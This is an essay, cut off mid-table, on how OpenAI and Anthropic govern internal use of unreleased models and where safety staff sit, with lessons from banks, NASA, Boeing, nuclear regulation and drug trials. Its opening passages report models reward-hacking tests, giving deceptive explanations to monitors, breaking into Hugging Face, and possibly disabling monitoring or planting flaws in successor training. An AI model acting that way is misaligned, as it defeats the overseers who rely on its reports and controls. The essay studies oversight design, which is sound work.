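Employees were using these models before their companies decided whether to sell them. IT之家, citing OpenAI, reports that a model used inside an AI company can have wide access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. A model with that access could leak secrets, disable monitoring or put a hidden flaw into the next model's training before any launch review. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released.

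A check at launch never happens if the company decides never to release the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on a widening gap between what the strongest models can do and what people can control. In November 2026, staff were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether they should go on training new ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

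Whether keeping a model in-house reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. It stops most customers from using the model to attack hospitals or design a pathogen. But the employees were worried about the models themselves. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on its tests, and the most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Such a model is most dangerous inside the company, where it has the most access. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

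Keeping a model in-house also shifts the interest in approval from the product organisation to the research organisation. The product organisation loses something it could have sold, while the research organisation gets a tool that no competitor can buy. A head of research who decides on internal use is therefore also deciding how fast the research organisation can work. Separating safety staff from the product side does not protect against this conflict of interest. OpenAI's safety teams currently report to the chief research officer, and this arrangement looks least suitable for decisions about internal use.

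One event from August 2026 counts against that conclusion. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems with little or no human help. It paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Glaese, a safety executive who works for the head of research, said researchers would have to stop work on their training runs until the runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In this case, someone inside the research organisation was stopping other researchers' work on safety grounds, though only weeks after a breach that had embarrassed the whole company.

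OpenAI has since built part of this authority into its systems. Its "Control Room" can stop a research job's model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is in the system that runs the models, so it works even if the researchers who set up the job didn't include an off switch. Speed matters more when stopping a running job than at a launch, where a committee can take a week to read a report.

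Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, and every model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model goes into use between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk, so outsiders may read about the danger a month after the work began. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an earlier check, the company's review before internal deployment.

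On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several delays, and reports differ on which one lasts six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a six-week delay to a model's public release and its use by employees. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports a six-week delay to pre-training of the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

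Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the training delay was not a response to any incident. He considered six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors did not mind, though other news may have moved them.

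These are real restrictions on the research organisation, and they came from the chief executive. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is wary of Anthropic's record and writes that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

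*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delays, calls for a law that would not depend on a chief executive's good intentions. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally, and when they launch it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work. Without such a law, Amodei can shorten Anthropic's own 14-day delay whenever he likes. METR staff working inside the company might notice, but they could not prevent it.

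## How jobs, managers and careers differ between the teams

The executives who approve a release depend on evidence and code from people several levels below them. Some of those people do such different work that companies have a practical reason to put them in separate departments. For example, engineers who build applications at customers' offices, and investigators who look for hackers among a company's users, have little in common with the people who train models. But alignment researchers have much the same skills as the research engineers who make models more capable, so the argument for separating those two groups has to be about incentives.

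### Five jobs at Anthropic

A product engineer builds what customers see. Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Code* (2026) asks for an expert in React, a toolkit for building interfaces, who will talk to the developers who use the tool and help researchers test the model. A similar advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer, Claude.ai*, describes the job as product engineering "first and foremost". A forward-deployed engineer builds applications inside a customer's systems and, according to Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, spends 25–50% of the time travelling. Anthropic lists this job under sales.

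The research engineer in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) designs practice tasks for the model, writes the rewards that separate good code from bad, and works out why the model improved or didn't. Alignment researchers also run training experiments, often to make a safety method fail. One project in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train a language model to subvert the company's safety techniques and see how well it succeeds. The safeguards investigator in Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* looks for people who use Claude in cyberattacks and tries to stop them.

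Job advertisements rarely state how the company will judge the person it hires, so the last column of the table is an inference from each job's tasks. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* came closest, defining success as a finished system that customers use, that measurably changes their work, and that passes tests agreed for that customer.

| Job at Anthropic | Main tasks | Background | Annual salary | Likely measure of success |
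|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer, Claude Code | Build and maintain coding tools; talk to their users | Six or more years of work; expert in building interfaces | $320,000–625,000 | Usage, speed and reliability |
| Forward-deployed engineer | Build applications in customers' systems | Four or more years in technical work with customers | $200,000–300,000 | Applications that customers go on using |
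| Research engineer, coding | Design training tasks and rewards; run experiments | Strong software engineering; reinforcement learning helps | $500,000–850,000 | Gains in the model's coding ability |
| Alignment researcher | Test safety methods; assess models before release | Software or machine-learning engineering; some AI research | $350,000–500,000 | Findings that change a model or a policy |
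| Safeguards investigator | Find and disrupt the use of Claude in cyberattacks | Mid-level; cybersecurity | $230,000–290,000 | Misuse found and stopped |

The research engineer's lowest salary equals the alignment researcher's highest. Part of this gap may reflect a general rise in pay rather than a penalty for choosing safety, because the alignment advertisement dates from early 2026 and the research one from that summer. OpenAI's advertisements, which are closer in date, show no such gap. Its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), posted in April, listed a range of $295,000 to $445,000, the same range the company offered in June for a post-training job. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* lists $380,000 to $500,000.

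Investigators and forward-deployed engineers earn lower salaries than researchers. Which of the two jobs pays more varies by company. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* describes a team that looks especially for new kinds of misuse and gives its findings to the staff who write policies and build safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI offered $288,000 to $425,000 for this job and $185,000 to $300,000 for a forward-deployed engineer in healthcare. Incentive payments may make up some of the difference, since Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers may receive them on top of salary.

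Safety researchers and other researchers could often do each other's jobs. OpenAI tells applicants to its agent safety team that they need no experience in safety or alignment, and it welcomes people who only recently came to see the subject as critical. In spring 2026, OpenAI put the job described in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) in its Research department and the misalignment job in Safety Systems, with the same top salary. Outsiders can't easily see a difference in the work that would explain why the jobs are in separate departments.

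Four of the five jobs in the table, all but the investigator's, include writing tests of what a model does. The research engineer and the alignment researcher use these tests for opposite purposes. Someone who has spent a month improving a reward for good code wants it to work, and is badly placed to look for ways a model could cheat it. A company can have a second person look for them. That person could sit at the next desk and have the same manager, unless the manager punished them for finding any.

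### Managers of products, research and safety

A product manager at Anthropic sets the plan for part of Claude Code and turns research advances into features. Anthropic wants candidates with at least five years of combined product management and engineering experience, including a year as a professional engineer. Product teams see the results of their work quickly. Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, was an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). He helped launch the company's coding tool, Codex, and recalled in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that customers started using it on the first day and that his colleagues measured everything in paid subscriptions.

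Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in April 2025 that the company had only about 25 product managers. He wanted to keep the number low because he thought too many would produce ideas and presentations faster than anyone could build products. In French-Owen's experience, engineering managers on ChatGPT were mostly hands-off, and they hired good people and tried to remove obstacles for them. Managers who work with customers have a more commercial job. The person hired for OpenAI's *Manager, Technical Deployment Leads (TDL), Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* role is responsible for the business value customers get as well as for the technology.

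Research managers have less control over what their staff do each day. When French-Owen joined OpenAI and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though the company had one by the time he left. The leader of Codex advised him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive" who follows an idea to see how it turns out. Research leads therefore direct work mainly by allocating computing power. Mark Chen said on Ashlee Vance's *Core Memory* podcast in late 2025 that every month or two, he and Jakub Pachocki reviewed and ranked about 300 research projects and decided which should get chips.

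A research lead has to judge people by whether they ran a good experiment and gave up at a sensible time, not simply by whether their projects worked. Suppose a lead funds ten researchers, each with a project that has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, which may make the group a good investment, but on average nine of the ten researchers will end the year without a success. Product managers make such judgments less often because they can see within weeks whether customers like a feature. French-Owen thought the best research managers saw how separate efforts could fit together in a larger training run, and he considered such people very scarce.

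This freedom causes a problem for safety work. According to French-Owen, most research at OpenAI happened because someone got a researcher interested in a problem, and problems that seemed boring or solved probably went untouched. But some boring work is necessary, such as running the same biological-weapons test on every new model. OpenAI has advertised for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* to help with important alignment and safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner". A company could also give routine tests to a separate group whose managers assign the work. The need to get routine tests done is a better argument for separation than any difference in skill, and it applies more to evaluators than to alignment researchers.

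The head of a safety team may do their best work by delaying a launch, but nobody can see the harm that the delay prevented. In an invented example, launching on time has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Waiting three weeks for a better filter would reduce the chance to 1% and cost the company $20 million in sales. The delay would prevent $40 million of harm on average, so the safety lead should ask for it. However, 19 times out of 20 the launch would have gone well without the delay. If a competitor releases a similar model that month and nothing happens, colleagues will remember the delay for the $20 million in lost sales.

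Executives can judge a safety lead fairly only by considering the evidence available at the time, as a good research manager does with a failed experiment. Product managers have little practice at this, which is one argument for putting safety staff in research. But a head of research who fully understands the odds may still want to use the chips for other work and go ahead with the launch.

Some safety managers have jobs tied to the launch date. The person hired as Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* connects the research, product and safety teams with the people who run the models for customers, and gets safeguards ready for each release. Success in that job would naturally mean launching on time with working filters. Companies need people like this, but if such managers fill most of the senior safety posts, few employees will have jobs in which asking for a delay counts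 as doing well.

### One title and several ladders

Many researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic share the title "member of technical staff", which Bell Labs used decades earlier for its scientists and engineers. Anthropic has explained on its careers page that large models have broken down the boundary between research and engineering, so its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. The shared title also removes a source of resentment, because in many laboratories research scientists ranked above engineers and often needed a doctorate.

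People who share the title can still differ in rank. Anthropic tells applicants that the years of experience they need depend on the position's "internal job level". It also advertises jobs under ordinary titles such as "Staff" engineer, a senior grade at many technology companies, usually for someone who influences technical decisions across several teams but manages no one. The top salary for the Claude Code job is almost twice the bottom one, so an engineer can rise a long way without becoming a manager. Mike Krieger likewise gave up his post as Anthropic's product chief to build things in Labs.

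French-Owen wrote that OpenAI had historically promoted people mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. Some very capable leaders were poor at presenting to the whole company or at office politics, which he thought mattered less there than it would elsewhere. He had worked there for only about a year and was proud of his team, so he may not have noticed the people whose ideas were passed over. He also saw the system changing as OpenAI hired more senior leaders from outside.

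Promotion for ideas suits some safety jobs better than others. A product engineer can point to a launch, and an alignment researcher can point to a paper or a method that made a model more honest. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that is supposed to publish its results and get the promising ones into OpenAI's released models. An evaluator who stops a bad launch has nothing comparable to show, and secrecy may prevent them from describing the work to their next employer. French-Owen believed that most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished. He also found that it dealt more with practical harms, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than with theoretical ones, such as a model seeking power.

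Few people have spent long on these ladders, so nobody can yet tell how well they work over a whole career. After a year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to its IPO prospectus. If the earlier estimate of 2,300 for the end of 2025 is right, more than half of the September 2026 employees had joined in the previous nine months.

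### Moving between teams

OpenAI built Codex with a group that worked across formal team boundaries. It had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people from sales and marketing, and one product manager. The group combined two existing teams and went from the first line of code to launch in seven weeks. Three or four groups had already built prototypes without asking permission. When the team needed experienced help to meet its launch date, it asked ChatGPT's managers, and two engineers arrived the next day.

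That speed depended on people whom French-Owen describes as senior and needing little direction, and on a company willing to let them work until midnight. This is one participant's account of one success, but it suggests that engineers can move easily between teams when both teams want the same launch. A safety team would probably wait longer than a day if it asked for two engineers to help delay a product.

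Researchers also move to the product side. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI. Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who then ran applications, and the other two were to report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman (2026) noted in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that none of the three would report to Chen, the head of research. This may mean that they wanted to build products. A former OpenAI researcher thought instead that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt a rival's fundraising, and that money had drawn most of the people who left.

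The choice between these jobs is harder for people who worry about AI. In a 2023 review of work at leading AI companies, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, was most positive about jobs in safety research, information security and governance, and urged caution about jobs that mainly make models more capable. It also warned that working at such a company could change a person's views. In 2024, after criticism of its job board, it limited its OpenAI listings to jobs it considered directly related to safety or security.

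That is more permissive than Bengio's call to leave, but it depends on telling the two kinds of job apart. OpenAI's agent safety researchers train agents to avoid harmful actions "while preserving useful autonomy". If they succeed, customers will trust the agents with more work and OpenAI will sell more of them. An applicant learns more by asking what would happen if a test went badly, who decides what they may publish, and whether anyone on the team has ever delayed a release. The answers aren't in the advertisements, but people who recently left the team may know them.

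### Shares as a common incentive

Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic receive shares, as other employees do. OpenAI uses the same words, "generous equity" and performance bonuses for eligible employees, to describe pay for an alignment job in Research, a misalignment job in Safety Systems, an abuse investigator and an engineer who installs systems in hospitals. Anthropic offers equity to both its alignment researchers and its forward-deployed engineers. Neither company publishes the amounts by team, so safety staff may hold more or less than colleagues of the same rank.

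At Anthropic, someone's starting date probably affects their wealth more than their department does. Employees and others held stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, worth $98.2 billion on June 30, 2026, after subtracting what they would have to pay, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That averages about $18.5 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, but almost nobody holds that amount. The average option lets its holder buy a share for $2.89, while the company bought back shares that April for $25.91. Most of the options must therefore date from when the company was worth far less, and early employees hold much of the value.

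Mint reported that the prospectus assumed a listing price of $74 a share. At that price, a hypothetical employee with 10,000 options at the average exercise price would gain about $711,000. If a cancelled launch cut the share price by 10%, that gain would fall by $74,000, even for a safety researcher with an independent reporting line.

Nearly half of the $98.2 billion, about $48 billion, was in options that employees could not yet use. Companies normally release such options in stages while a person works there, and people who leave lose the rest. This may discourage dissent more than the share price does. A researcher who objects to a launch will seldom change the value of the whole company, but could lose their job and every option they have not yet earned.

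Wealth can also make people more independent. In April, Anthropic paid current and former employees and other selected holders about $4.7 billion for shares, and someone who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign. After the listing, eligible holders could sell only up to 10% of the shares covered by the sale restrictions from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company's annual results for 2026. Until then, much of their money depends on what investors think of the company's next few months.

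Charitable pledges weaken the link a little, because staff who have given away most of their shares have less to gain personally from a launch. They may still want a large sum to reach their chosen cause. Anthropic matches some employees' donations of shares. According to thezvi, it also created a class of shares that gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. The published figures do not show whether safety staff pledge more than others.

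A company could pay its evaluators more in cash and less in shares. This would give them less financial reason to want any particular launch, but their pay would fall behind their colleagues' whenever the share price rose. Many of them could work as research engineers, so some would ask for a transfer.

### When Claude writes most of the code

Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, Mint reported, citing the prospectus. From July to September, Anthropic's engineers each added an average of 45 times as much code a day as they had in 2024. If people wrote the remaining 10% by hand, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as an engineer produced in total in 2024. More likely, the company counted different things in the two figures, or people also used AI heavily for the part that counts as their own.

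More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, and Anthropic had an interest in impressing investors. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but it is also a poor measure because it depends on demand and prices as well as effort. Daily work did change, though. Krieger, then still product chief, told Rachitsky in mid-2025 that as Claude wrote more of the code, the delays moved to deciding what to build and merging the finished changes. Anthropic had to rebuild the system that merges them.

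Claude has not yet replaced Anthropic's staff, which grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. That November, the company was still offering up to $625,000 for an engineer on Claude Code. It increasingly wants engineers to choose problems and check answers. Research engineers write rewards and automatic checks that a model's code has to pass, product engineers work with researchers on shared tests, and both can have Claude write much of their code. Product managers who used to be engineers can build working prototypes without waiting for an engineer. These jobs are becoming more alike, which makes it easier for people to move between product and research.

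Code reviewers' jobs are becoming harder. Suppose an engineer used to write 200 lines of code a day and now submits 9,000 with the help of an AI model. A careful reviewer who can read 1,000 lines a day would need nine days to read one day of that engineer's work. In practice, reviewers have to rely on automatic tests and other models to check most of the code, and choose which parts to read themselves.

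That choice matters for safety even on a product team. Some of the code Claude writes may be used to monitor Claude or help train its successor, and a hidden flaw there could affect every later model. The engineers who approve such changes may work in research, in infrastructure or on Claude Code, and most do not have "safety" in their title. A safety department can write the rules for which changes a person must read, but it is far too small to read all those changes itself.

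## What banks, aviation, nuclear power and medicine show about independent safety staff

AI companies have employed safety staff in significant numbers for only a few years. Banks, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and drug companies have for decades employed people to check the work of colleagues who usually earn more and work to a deadline. The record from these industries includes disasters, public inquiries and, in banking, statistics. But an organisation that gives its checkers real power tends to be cautious in other ways too, which makes it hard to tell how much the checkers themselves contribute to safety.

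### Banks

Researchers can compare banks because there are many of them, they publish detailed accounts, and they all went through the same crisis in 2007 and 2008. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups, from 1995 to 2010. They scored each one on an index that combined six facts, mostly from its public filings. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

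They then compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Across the sample that fall was 4.7%. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had a tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. That would be a modest reduction in the average fall, from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

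A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so its lower risk may be wrongly credited to the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. The banks that Russia's 1998 financial crisis hurt most did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, and it remained weaker for the next decade. To test whether risk management itself reduced tail risk, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's risk management score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998. A bank's own preferences should have had little influence on that, and the link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk remained. The test is sensible, though banks of similar size also share supervisors and lines of business.

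Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures the risk officer's status and the board's attention to risk, but not whom the officer reports to. When they compared each bank with itself over time, only the full index had a clear link with tail risk. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight did on its own, so the study gives a company little reason to copy only one feature.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to. This information was available for only 85 of the 372 American banks in the initial sample. The officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 and to the chief executive at six. The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, returns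 at banks where the officer reported to the board were about 24 percentage points higher than at the remaining banks, and returns at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive were about 28 points lower.

The result strongly favors having safety staff report to the board, but it depends on only 13 banks. Most of the remaining 72 banks had no risk officer on the executive board, yet they did better than the six whose officer reported to the chief executive. Having a risk officer who reports to the chief executive is unlikely to be so much worse than having none. Those six banks probably differed in some way that the researchers could not measure, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid method of ruling this out.

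Their result on risk committees is more useful for designing a check. In one of their models, having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting it held in 2006 with returns about 5 points higher. By that arithmetic, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. The figures shouldn't be taken literally, but a committee that rarely meets is plainly not evidence of control.

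British politicians reached a similar view after taxpayers had rescued several banks. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up by both Houses of Parliament, wrote that the three lines of defence had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security" (quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*). Schuett proposed this same model for AI companies. The commission's *Changing banking for good* (2013) attributed the model's failure partly to banks blurring the lines and partly to the staff who earned revenue having more status than those who checked them. The commission thought that "mere organisational change" was very unlikely to be enough.

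The commission still wanted separate lines, with protection for the people in them. It recommended that a bank should need its non-executive directors' agreement before dismissing or punishing the chief risk officer, the head of compliance or the head of internal audit, and that a named director should be personally responsible for the independence of each. It supported letting risk staff help judge the performance of revenue-earning staff but warned against the reverse. It also noted that compliance staff who help develop a product may find it harder to check that product later, a drawback of embedding that AI companies seldom mention.

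A few years before the British bank HBOS had to be rescued in 2008, it dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job for warning that the bank's sales culture was out of control. HBOS denied this, and an inquiry by KPMG, the bank's own auditor, sided with the bank. As with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, outsiders could not establish the motive. The commission's rule would have required directors from outside the management to examine the case before the dismissal.

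Parliament later enacted a senior managers regime, which makes named people answerable for particular decisions, as the chair of the Treasury Committee noted, but it did not end the confusion about who is responsible for what. In *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor describe interviews with 19 British finance staff, nine in revenue-earning or operating roles and ten in risk and compliance. Firms interpreted the model differently, and many in the first group felt that it had only relabelled what they already did. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, concluded from the wider research that strong risk staff can limit extreme losses when the bank's business model and culture are compatible with them.

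### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue them.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that this account "did not reflect reality". Employees had the right to stop work but rarely used it. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without any analysis to support the decision, even when they had the tools to do the analysis.

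In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA's headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power over anomalies mattered because managers had gradually come to treat the loss of foam on earlier flights as a maintenance problem. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

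NASA created such an authority, and a launch decision in June 2006 showed its limits. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still break off and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. Neither man appealed, since the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The objectors had separate managers and a formal vote, but the administrator still made the decision, though he had to make it openly and despite their recorded objections.

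The 22 shuttle missions flown without a death after Columbia are only weak evidence that the reforms worked. Before the reforms, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about two in three. The accident board expected the extra care after an accident to fade, so it wanted changes to the organisation as well as promises of vigilance.

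### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not understood this software well enough to assess it independently.

The FAA leaves much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. It used to appoint these employees at Boeing, but in 2009 Boeing began choosing and managing them itself. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by a House of Representatives committee, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

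In September 2019 Boeing changed its reporting lines so that engineers throughout the company would answer to the chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units and aircraft programmes. A new product safety group would report to the chief engineer and to a committee of the board. Boeing also reorganised the unit that does certification work for the FAA.

In 2024, an expert panel that the FAA convened on Congress's orders found that Boeing's reorganised certification unit gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who goes on unpaid leave. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed. Of the five dimensions of separation, Boeing had changed the reporting line but had not finished changing pay.

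A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed it for a repair, and nobody had replaced the four bolts that held it. The engineers' new reporting line could do little to prevent this, because the pressure was on the factory. An AI company could make the same mistake by protecting its evaluators from pressure but not the staff who run its monitoring systems or approve changes to its training code.

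### Nuclear power

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from them. Critics said the commission was too committed to promoting nuclear power to regulate it properly. At hearings in the early 1970s, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems it was defending. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving its promotion and research work to a new energy agency and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

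This is the most complete separation among these cases, covering managers, money, legal powers and careers, but it did not make the regulator independent at once. The NRC had new managers but took over the old commission's regulatory staff, who had spent years helping the industry to grow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting the industry still influenced how the NRC regulated.

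Separation also did not stop regulators from considering the industry's costs. In 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the operator expense had played a large part in the delay.

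After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators added their own check by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect and grade each power station. Many of the inspectors are on loan from other stations. Chief executives learn the grades in front of one another, and the industry's insurer considers the grades too. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this worked because an accident at any station threatened all of them. The inspectors also knew the machinery well and had no stake in the station they were grading.

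Critics blame the NRC for making new power stations slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An independent regulator gets blamed for accidents but gets little credit for cheap electricity, so it has its own reason to err toward delay. Advocates of independent safety staff at AI companies should expect the same complaint, which will sometimes be fair.

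### Medicine

Every company that sells a medicine in the European Union must name a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, meaning the monitoring of side effects. This person must live and work in the European Economic Area and be available at all times, and the company must tell regulators who the person is. The company must also give the person enough authority to influence how it monitors safety. The person can be an employee of the company and has no general power to withdraw a medicine.

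The arrangement depends on the company's data reaching the named person. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that the drug company Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients, including 15,161 reports of deaths, many of which may have had nothing to do with the medicines. Inspectors from the British regulator had found the gap, which having a named person had not prevented. The agency later concluded that the missing reports did not change its view of the medicines' safety.

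EU law gives a stronger power to a different employee, the qualified person for manufacturing, who must certify each batch of a medicine before the company can sell it. Companies accept this internal veto because the certifier checks test results against an agreed specification in the medicine's licence and seldom has to argue about acceptable risk.

Clinical trials use a stricter separation. In a large trial, neither the patients' doctors nor the company running it usually knows which patients are getting the drug and which the placebo. A data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group during the trial and can recommend stopping it. This makes it harder for the people with the most to gain from a good result to bias the evidence.

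In the late 1980s many doctors prescribed heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to save lives. A trial funded by the American government tested this, and in April 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping the use of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the final count in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Of 755 patients taking either drug, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo.

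Boards like this one also agree on a stopping rule in advance, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect, the usual test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Using that test five times as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. Boards therefore require stronger evidence at early checks, and they decide how strong before there are results that anyone might want to defend.

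A trial's monitoring board can also be independent only on paper. In a trial of the painkiller Vioxx that ended in 2000, the board noticed more heart problems among patients taking the drug and let the trial continue. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2007 that the board's chair had a family shareholding in Merck, which made the drug and sponsored the trial, and received a consulting contract from the company shortly before the trial ended. That doesn't prove the shares influenced the decision, but it shows why a company whose evaluators all hold its shares can't compare them with a good trial board.

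### A number in place of a veto

Google's software developers want to release new features often, while the engineers who keep its services running know that most failures follow a change. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, explains how the company uses an "error budget" to settle this recurring dispute without giving anyone a veto.

The product's managers first decide how reliable a service needs to be. Suppose they choose 99.9% availability over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may fail for 43.2 of them. The developers can use those minutes as they like. If a faulty release makes a fifth of requests fail for half an hour, and traffic is steady, it uses up the equivalent of six minutes and leaves 37.2. When no minutes are left, the developers stop releasing new features until the service is reliable enough again, though they can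 still fix security problems.

Monitoring systems that neither side controls measure the failures, so the reliability engineers don't have to persuade anyone that a launch feels risky. Developers who have nearly used up their budget have a reason to test more carefully. The method also discourages too much caution, since a team that never uses its budget is probably releasing too slowly. It works because online services fail often, in small ways, and recover. It would not work for reactor meltdowns, because an acceptable budget would go unused for decades and then a single accident would exceed it.

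### Four conditions for a sound comparison

Each of these checks relied on things outside the organisation chart. Four recur, and AI companies have them to different degrees.

| Field | Agreed measure of harm | Outside authority | Time between releases | Experts who did not build the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
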